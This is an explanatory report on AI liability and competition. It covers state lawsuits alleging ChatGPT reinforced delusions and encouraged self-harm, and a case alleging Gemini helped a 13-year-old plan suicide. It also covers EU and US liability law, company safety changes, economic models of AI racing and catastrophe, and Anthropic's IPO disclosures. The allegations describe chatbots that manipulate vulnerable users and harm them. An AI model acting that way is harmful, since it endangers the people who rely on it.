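Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, after opening a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the university shooting. On October 14, eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while designing it to win users' trust in ways that reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) stresses that nobody has proven these allegations in court.

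The eight states rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that someone has endangered the community's health or safety. A state that shows OpenAI misled consumers about safety may not need to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with how ChatGPT treats teenagers, and the states may struggle to justify it under consumer law.

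OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Its spokesman said that no system is perfect and that the company wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by statute much of what US courts are still deciding. Its Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. It is also liable for defects caused by later updates under its control. Older models stay under the 1985 rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

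The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine how the product works. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

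When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions could help a family that suspects a chatbot's training made it dangerous but has only the chat logs. They help less when a model raises the chance of a crime that might have happened anyway, because the claimant still has to show that a causal link is likely.

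Some harms remain outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for work, so it would not cover most of the cost to businesses of a large cyberattack. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The defence could apply to an alignment failure that no test could have revealed. The directive also does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful answer was only information.

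Free and open-source software is exempt from liability if its developers make or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free is therefore exempt, but a business that builds the model into a paid product is liable for that product. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid hosting would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue people and companies whose careless use of AI caused harm, including some harms that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Each of the 27 member states therefore still applies its own law to claims based on carelessness.

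### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small compared with Anthropic's revenue of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026.

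New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, so both states mainly require developers to state their precautions and follow them.

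Neither law lets victims of a catastrophe sue for damages under it. But a developer's published framework could help them in an ordinary negligence case, because they could compare what the developer promised with what it did, and this gives developers a reason to promise little.

Two other California laws bear more directly on the injury cases. Since January 2026, one has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The other requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks, and it allows people injured by a violation to sue. A November 2026 case over Google's Gemini chatbot, which allegedly helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, relies on the companion chatbot law (Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026)).

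The federal government has tried to limit such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject a moratorium on state AI regulation. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute or stop its courts from applying ordinary liability law. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome and to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that others commit with their models. Such a law could help OpenAI in the university shooting cases. Congress had not passed one by October, and the attorney general of Kansas did not seem to expect federal legislation soon (The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

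### What companies changed, and when

If lawsuits made companies more careful, companies should make changes after the lawsuits that address the alleged defects. The main changes at Character and OpenAI only partly fit this pattern.

| Date | Change | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character announces crisis messages and changes for minors | Garcia's lawsuit, within a day |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders | *Raine* came three weeks later |
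| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine*, five weeks earlier |
| November 2025 | Character ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Garcia's lawsuit 13 months earlier, then more lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a new state law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | *Raine*, five months earlier |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | *Raine* and seven lawsuits in November 2025 |
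| April 2026 | OpenAI describes stronger handling of threats | The Tumbler Ridge shooting, two months earlier |

The parental controls are the best evidence that a lawsuit mattered. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued, and they addressed a weakness that the case had made public. A week is a short time to design such a system, so the lawsuit may have sped up work already under way. The break reminders cannot have been a response to *Raine*, though OpenAI may have had Garcia's case in mind.

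Character's biggest change was to stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company as calling these steps "more conservative than our peers". It made the change after new lawsuits, but also weeks after California passed its companion chatbot law, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, after a Reuters investigation and pressure from senators. This suggests that publicity and the threat of regulation can lead companies to make such changes without a family's lawsuit.

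But lawsuits also lead to publicity and regulation. The Los Angeles Times reports that the prominent cases prompted California's politicians to pass new chatbot safety bills. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards from AI companies in a letter that referred to at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The lawsuits probably changed products more through publicity and regulation than through any damages companies had paid.

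Customer demand can work against the pressure from lawsuits, as the history of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, before *Raine*, and brought it back within days because users complained. It withdrew the model for good six months later, the day after Wan died, and explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Lawsuits may have contributed, but OpenAI kept the model until few people wanted it.

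Most of these changes protect children, but three of the five people whose deaths are described in the California petition were adults. Age checks would not have helped them, though crisis messages and better handling of delusions might have. There is no good public evidence yet on how many injuries any of these measures prevent.

### Character's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026 (Character Technologies, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. On December 2, Character announced that it would sell its app and business to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, for $24.7 million in cash. Disney would pay another $20 million for a technology licence. Neither sale is final until a judge approves it (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and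 ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The next day, attorneys general who opposed the sales asked to delay the hearing by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

Liability was only one cause of Character.AI's failure. Its founders left for Google in 2024, and by August 2025 the startup was looking for a buyer or new investors. It then had annualised revenue of about $30 million and faced two lawsuits over harm to children, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. By October 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", but that statement does not show how much each contributed.

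The bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company and turns any damages into claims on whatever money is left. Character wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so that the buyers would not inherit its liability for past injuries. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million, about five months of the company's recent losses. If, for example, $20 million remained after paying bankruptcy costs and any lenders with a prior right to payment, ordinary creditors with $200 million in valid claims would get 10 cents on the dollar. This is the judgment-proof problem in practice, although insurance might pay some claims.

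Families who settled with Character and Google early in 2026 may be better protected, depending on whether they have been paid and how much of the money comes from Google. Later claimants can still try to sue Google, which is not bankrupt, but they would have to show that it shared responsibility. More than 40 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' data, and Character now says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but the court would also have to ensure that someone preserves the chat records that families need as evidence.

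## What economic models say about competition and safety

In most of the calculations so far, one developer weighed its own gains against its own liabilities. To add a rival, economists use game theory, a method for working out what each side will do when its result also depends on the other's choice.

Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs six more months of safety testing. Each can wait or release early. The figures below are invented and show the companies' profits.

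| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5 each | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| A releases early | A earns 7, B earns 1 | 2 each |

Company A earns more by releasing early, whatever B does. If B waits, A earns 7 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. B is in the same position, so both release early and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 5 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when no manager is reckless or mistaken, and an unenforced promise to wait doesn't solve it, because each company would earn more by breaking the promise.

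The companies' choices depend on the payoffs. If a company that released early while the other waited earned 4 instead of 7, perhaps because customers left once the better-tested model came out, each company would wait if it expected the other to wait, but would still rush if it expected the other to rush. In the original game, a fine of 3 for early release would make waiting the better choice whatever the other company did. Economists disagree about competition in AI largely because their different assumptions lead to different payoffs.

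### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

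Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader wins and the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth it if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

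*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford a safety of 0.4. A narrow lead is dangerous because the second team could win by cutting only a few more corners.

The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

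| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. In the first row, each of five equal teams has a one in five chance of winning, so its own safety will probably never matter, but cutting corners raises its chance of winning. Knowledge adds to the danger because it gives a team that is weak, or has a rival close behind, a reason to take risks.

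Both patterns have exceptions. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. But it is always at least as safe if teams know no one's capability, including their own. This seems to favour secrecy about progress, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve.

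These percentages follow from a scoring rule in which each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so they are not forecasts. Some real safety work doesn't involve that trade-off. For example, a coding agent that deletes fewer files by mistake is both safer and easier to sell. The race in the model also ends when the first AI is built, so nobody can learn from a small failure and correct it.

### How much liability a single company should face

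Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when companies will release a product that may be unsafe. They begin with one company, whose product has a probability λ of being unsafe. A safe product earns the company a profit *B* and gives consumers a further benefit *C*. An unsafe product does harm *D* to society, and the company pays *L* of that in liability.

If there is only one chance to release, the company gains from release when (1 − λ)*B* > λ*L*, which means

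λ/(1 − λ) < *B*/*L*

Society gains when (1 − λ)(*B* + *C*) > λ*D*, or

λ/(1 − λ) < (*B* + *C*)/*D*

The company and society agree at every level of risk only if the right-hand sides are equal, so that *D*/*L* = (*B* + *C*)/*B*. Subtracting 1 from each side gives

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*

The left side is the ratio of the harm the company doesn't pay for to the harm it does, and the right side is the ratio of the benefit it doesn't collect to the benefit it does. If the two ratios are equal, the effects of leaving out that harm and benefit cancel out.

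Suppose the profit is $100 million, consumers gain another $60 million and an unsafe product would do $8 billion of harm. The right-hand side is 0.6, so liability should be $5 billion, since the company then avoids paying for $3 billion of the harm, or 0.6 times what it pays. Both the company and society can expect to gain from release as long as the chance of harm is below 1.96%. With full liability of $8 billion, the company's cut-off falls to 1.23% and it withholds some products that are worth releasing. With liability of only $1 billion, the cut-off rises to 9.1%. The company would then release a product with a 5% chance of harm, expecting to gain $45 million, while society as a whole would expect to lose $248 million.

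Full liability is therefore too much for a company that cannot collect its product's full value, as with the useful model described earlier that a fully liable developer wouldn't release. But the condition assumes that the company can pay. For Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack and the same ratio of 0.6, liability would have to be about $3.1 trillion, more than three times what Anthropic was worth in June 2026.

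The same condition holds when the company can also choose when to release. The full model has two periods. If the company releases in the first, it learns for certain whether the product is safe and can withdraw an unsafe one before the second. If it waits, it can run tests that catch some unsafe products. When both periods count equally and the tests catch less than half of unsafe products, the company releases either immediately or never, and testing makes no difference to its decision.

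### Why two companies may release too early or too late

Choi and colleagues add a first-mover advantage when they model two companies. A company that releases a safe product early keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives later, for instance because its users have supplied data for improving the product or would find it costly to switch. The two products' risks can also be correlated, because developers use similar methods and may build on the same models. Distillation probably strengthens this correlation.

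In this example, each product has a 50% chance of being unsafe. The risks are correlated, so the chance that both products are safe is 40% instead of 25%. A safe product with the whole market earns $100 million per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker $120 million. When both companies are in the market, they split these sums. Tests catch every unsafe product. Releasing without a test loses $10 million on average, so the companies' combined profit would be highest if both waited. The table shows each company's expected profit over both periods.

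| Share the early company keeps | Both wait | Only one releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $30m each | $32m for the early one, $18m for the other | $25m each |
| 70% | $30m each | $28m for the early one, $22m for the other | $25m each |
| 60% | $30m each | $24m for the early one, $26m for the other | $25m each |

If the early company keeps 80% of the market, the companies are in the prisoner's dilemma again and both release early. If it keeps 60%, waiting is better whatever the rival does. If it keeps 70%, both could wait or both could release early. Each company would wait if it trusted the other to wait, but if it expected the other to release early, it would do the same, because it would earn $25 million instead of $22 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. This fear makes early release possible over a much wider range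 of conditions.

Correlation between the two risks adds to the pressure because a head start in the market only benefits a company if its rival's product also turns out to be safe. If the risks were independent, the companies in the 80% case could also wait for each other, though fear of missing out could still start a race.

The single-company condition no longer protects society here. Suppose consumers gain $60 million from a safe product and an unsafe one does $192 million of harm. Liability under the condition is then exactly the $120 million in the example, but in the 80% case both companies release early even though society would be better off if they waited. Raising liability to $150 million would make waiting the better choice in all three rows. Liability may therefore need to be heavier when companies compete than when a single company sells the same product.

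Competition can also make companies too slow, because each wants the other to release first. Suppose the products are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe. Tests now catch only 75% of unsafe products, liability is $100 million and the early company keeps 55% of the market. If both release early, each expects $10 million. If both wait, each expects about $7 million. If only one releases early, it expects $2 million, while the company that waits expects $18 million because it learns from its rival's experience at no cost. Each company therefore waits, and both earn less than if they had both released early.

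This is too slow for the companies, but not necessarily for everyone else. If consumers would gain another $60 million from a safe product, and an unsafe one would do more than about $190 million of harm, society is better off when both companies wait. Choi and colleagues find that waiting is best for society when the possible harm is large enough and later gains don't count for much more than early ones.

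For a given first-mover advantage, raising the chance that the products are unsafe first replaces the race with excessive waiting. Raising it further makes early release unattractive to everyone. Better testing doesn't always reduce racing or excessive waiting. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages, for example with public support for open-weight models, and regulating risky releases directly if that fails.

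In the model, an early release is also an experiment that the company can stop. A company can't stop a release with open weights, so the experiment loses its value to the company and waiting becomes more attractive. There might also be no second period if a catastrophe happens in the first.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI will cause a catastrophe.

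When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This is because a company's safety work matters only if that company wins, and a company with many rivals usually loses. Armstrong and colleagues reason similarly.

Companies may keep racing to build AGI even when the winner can expect to lose money. In an invented example, two companies are racing, and whichever builds AGI has a 50% chance of a success worth $10 billion to it and a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company $15 billion. On average, the winner loses $2.5 billion and the other company loses $7.5 billion. A company that drops out can expect to lose $7.5 billion because its rival will still build AGI, while staying in with a 50% chance of winning reduces its expected loss to $5 billion. Both companies therefore stay in, though both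 would be better off if nobody built AGI.

Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. If a catastrophe would hurt companies whether or not they take part, they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI, and even ask for regulation, while spending billions to build it.

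The example assumes that the remaining company is no more careful after its rival drops out. If it used the extra time to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 30%, the company that dropped out would expect to lose only $4.5 billion, and dropping out would be better than racing. In the model, a company can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals slow down in response.

Limits on resources such as computing power can make AGI more dangerous. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous it is depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, AGI has positive value to the companies, and extra resources can make it safer because companies use them for safety work as well as speed. For example, a company with 100 units of computing power might use 60 for speed and 40 for safety. If a law limited it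 to 70, it might use 50 for speed to stay in the race, leaving only 20 for safety.

Above the critical number, where the companies are racing for something with negative value, the effect reverses, and a limit on computing power makes AGI safer. The right policy on computing power therefore depends on how many serious competitors there are. A limit would also delay AGI in both cases, which might be useful in itself if researchers elsewhere used the time well. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. UChicago Harris also reports that a careful public project could encourage private companies to slow down.

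Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals (Polborn 2025). In that model, players compete by doing something unsafe, and all of them are in danger if they pass a threshold whose position nobody knows. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. So even economists who take catastrophe seriously do not always find that more competition is more dangerous.

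Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from rivalry. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to complete this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

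Gan distinguishes two reasons why companies refuse to delay. Each wants to win the commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the example, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard (the risk added up over time) by 0.083. Companies that merely preferred earlier profits and ignored the danger to their rivals would accept a delay that reduced the hazard by more than 0.0075. The month's delay reduces it by about eleven times that much, so the prize must be why they refuse.

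These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strongly they must care about winning to choose that. If real companies race for other reasons, the prize explains less of their speed than the model implies. The prize's share of the difference in risk also depends on the chance of catastrophe. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, that share is 65% when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% when the chance is 25%.

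### Ordinary errors in a supply chain

Competition looks better in Tsoy's model of a supply chain, because the deployers can improve safety and are also harmed by accidents. The deployers might be travel agencies whose chatbots all use one developer's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training, and the developer can improve the model for all of them.

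Tsoy writes a deployer's cost of producing one unit as

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*x* + *y*ʳ)ᵍ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how expensive errors are. The deployer collects *x* examples of safety data and the developer collects *y*. The exponent *r* is below 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for a particular business, and *g* sets how quickly errors fall as the data grows.

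A deployer with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can sell more. Some of the extra sales are taken from competitors, which benefits the deployer but not the industry as a whole. Competing deployers therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. With five deployers, products that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *g* = 1, each product has about 53% more effective safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, for a given effort by the developer.

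But the industry's profit is a low standard. If the calculation also counts what customers gain from the products, the deployers in this example collect about 3% less safety data than the best amount, and that still leaves out the direct harm that errors do to customers. Adding competitors does not necessarily make each product safer either. Going from two deployers to five in the same example reduces each product's safety data by about 17%, because each deployer sells less and so gains less from lower costs. With many deployers, the total can rise again because the developer has more customers for its own safety work.

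The developer's tendency to invest too little comes from the way it is paid. Suppose an extra round of safety training would cost the developer $3 million and save five deployers $1 million each. The total savings would exceed the cost, but the developer has to pay for the training before it negotiates fees with each deployer separately. If it captures half of each deployer's savings, it would get only $2.5 million, so it skips the training. The deployers would be willing to cover the $500,000 shortfall together, but no single negotiation includes all of them. Tsoy finds that developers invest more when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge for each token.

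These results apply to frequent, limited errors that become rarer with more training data. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, as well as products so disruptive that they drive competitors out of the market.

### Whether weak rules can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum safety standard can make the final product less safe. It studies a similar chain, in which a developer builds a general model and deployers in fields such as medicine or law adapt it. Both can pay to improve safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

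Suppose that, without any rule, the developer brings the model's safety to 6 and a hospital supplier raises it to 8. The developer doesn't stop at 3 because the supplier would then raise safety only to 5, and the product would earn less for both of them. Now a regulator requires the supplier's finished product to reach 7. The developer can stop at 3 after all, knowing that the supplier has to make up the difference. The supplier goes to 7 and no further, so a rule meant to guarantee safety has lowered it from 8 to 7. (These figures are invented, but Laufer and colleagues prove that such backfiring is possible for a broad class of cost functions.)

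It happens only when the standard is at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway, and it doesn't happen if the regulator sets a standard for the developer alone. Suitable standards for both companies can even leave both better off, because each can then invest without worrying that the other will do less in response.

Tsoy's model shows no backfiring. A standard below what deployers already achieve changes nothing, and a higher one increases their investment without reducing the developer's. The results probably differ because deployers respond differently when the developer does less. Tsoy's deployers replace all the missing safety work as long as they are investing themselves, so a weak standard gives the developer no new opportunity to leave the work to them. In the example above, the supplier replaces only part of it until the rule forces it to do more. Tsoy attributes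 the different results to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition and bargaining.

In both economic models, strict standards may lead companies to give up the product altogether. A regulator worried about regulation backfiring could check the developer's AI model as well as the finished product. This would also help with the underinvestment that Tsoy describes.

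### What would settle the disagreements

Some of these results appear to conflict only because they concern different kinds of harm. In Tsoy's model, deployers lose money when their own product fails, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever caused it. The same developer can be careful about errors that annoy its customers and careless about dangers to the world. Evidence that competition has made chatbots more reliable would be weak evidence that it has made a catastrophe less likely.

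The models conflict over how danger affects a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies in a market where a disaster would end both companies' profits, so one company's caution also protects the other. When the risk is low and the companies care little enough about the future, they always race. A high risk makes them slow down, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies can race even when AGI has negative value. One company's caution achieves more when it has a single rival than when several others would carry on regardless. In Gan's example with three companies, rivals slow down only partly when one company shows restraint, so that company's restraint has a much smaller effect than a common rule would.

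Sharing research can also make a race safer or more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when competitors are close, because the second team can overtake by taking slightly less care over safety. In Gan's model, if every company published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead by rushing, and the race would slow to the pace companies would set if they coordinated. The effect of sharing depends on whether a company can still gain a private lead. Real open-weight releases come later and are less complete than the sharing in Gan's scenario. They may reduce the value of a lead while also bringing more competitors close to the front, and the models don't show which effect is larger.

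Several of the disputed quantities can be measured. Researchers could use companies' sales records to count how many customers an early release wins and how many stay after a rival catches up. If most leave within months, the first-mover advantage is small and the race Choi and colleagues describe becomes less likely. Researchers could also estimate how correlated products' failures are by running the same tests on many models and counting how often they fail together. To see how much testing catches, they could compare the faults developers found before release with those users found later.

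To test whether developers shift resources from safety to speed when they face more rivals, researchers would need to know how each developer has divided its staff and computing power between safety and capability work over several years. They could then look for changes after a strong competitor entered the market. Published figures on computing power mostly separate final training runs from other research, not safety from capability. Even with better figures, researchers would struggle to classify work that serves both.

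*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether unsafe choices come mainly from people's taste for risk, the level of risk or their position in the race. The results point to falling behind. This fits the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take more risks. But the participants have far less at stake than a company does, and they don't answer to a board or investors. An experiment like this also cannot measure the chance that a real frontier system would cause a catastrophe, which is the number that matters most in the catastrophe models.

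## How rivals and investors affect release decisions

Unlike the participants in such an experiment, Anthropic and OpenAI have investors to satisfy. Anthropic had to explain its business in detail before it sold shares to the public in 2026. Both companies have written safety policies that depend on what their rivals do, and have held models back from release.

### What Anthropic told investors

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Reuters had seen a draft in September. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. The company called a "continuous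 and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

Revenue that depends on use can fall quickly, because customers who pay per token can switch to another company's model the next day. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reading of the prospectus, considers this slow growth for Anthropic and attributes it partly to models that customers disliked and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra. Astra came out only in September, the last month of the quarter, so it can explain little of the quarter's result.

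Anthropic's computing bills are much less flexible. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, it has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". The Journal put all such agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and noted that Anthropic cannot cancel most of them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives a total of $475 billion, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, that will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or 55% of what Anthropic took in per month in the third quarter.

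Losing customers reduces a developer's profit more when its costs are fixed. Suppose a developer takes in $6 billion a month and spends $5 billion, then loses a tenth of its revenue to a rival's better model. If it could also cut its costs by a tenth, its monthly profit would fall from $1 billion to $0.9 billion. If it couldn't cut them at all, its profit would fall to $0.4 billion. A developer in this position has a strong reason to respond quickly to a rival's model.

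But Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its November share sale brought in another $81 billion. It could lose a quarter's revenue and still have most of this left. The pressure to release comes from the prospect of slower growth and a lower share price, which a company can choose to accept, rather than from any danger of running out of cash. Because chip bills are fixed, a developer that pauses a training run can use the chips for safety research at little extra cost.

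Large customers may add to the pressure. The New Republic reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Both also sell Anthropic computing power. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". That gives it a financial reason to test before release, but withdrawing a model is hardest and most expensive once customers depend on it.

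A prospectus is weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Investors can sue if the company leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers list as many as they can. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says that long lists of risks are common. Some of Anthropic's admissions are still informative because they concern its own methods. It told investors that it needs frequent releases to stay competitive, but also that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. According to Mowshowitz, it also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use its models to speed up the development of their successors. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

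### What the 6% figure measures

In its draft, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety. It called the work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It also said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. The market may well reward the reliability that business customers pay for, but not the protection of people who aren't customers.

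Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. This is the best available figure, and it comes from a separate disclosure in September. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the same 6% share applied to that spending, safety research would have used about $360 million of computing power, or 2.2% of revenue. This estimate is rough because the sample week may have been unusual and Anthropic may not count all of that spending as research.

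The 6% also excludes salaries and the computing power that classifiers use to screen customers' conversations, which is counted as part of the cost of serving them. Anthropic has to decide how to classify work with two purposes, such as training a coding agent not to delete files, and a broad definition of safety would raise the figure. A single large training run during the week would lower it even if the safety researchers carried on as before.

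The figure also can't show whether Anthropic does enough safety work. If a developer doubled its safety computing while its total research computing quadrupled, the share used for safety would fall from 12% to 6%. Whether that was an improvement would depend on how fast the need for safety work grew. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If every advance needs its own safety tests, the same number of researchers would have about half as much time for each. Weekly figures would show whether the share falls before a major release, when commercial pressure should be greatest.

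### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

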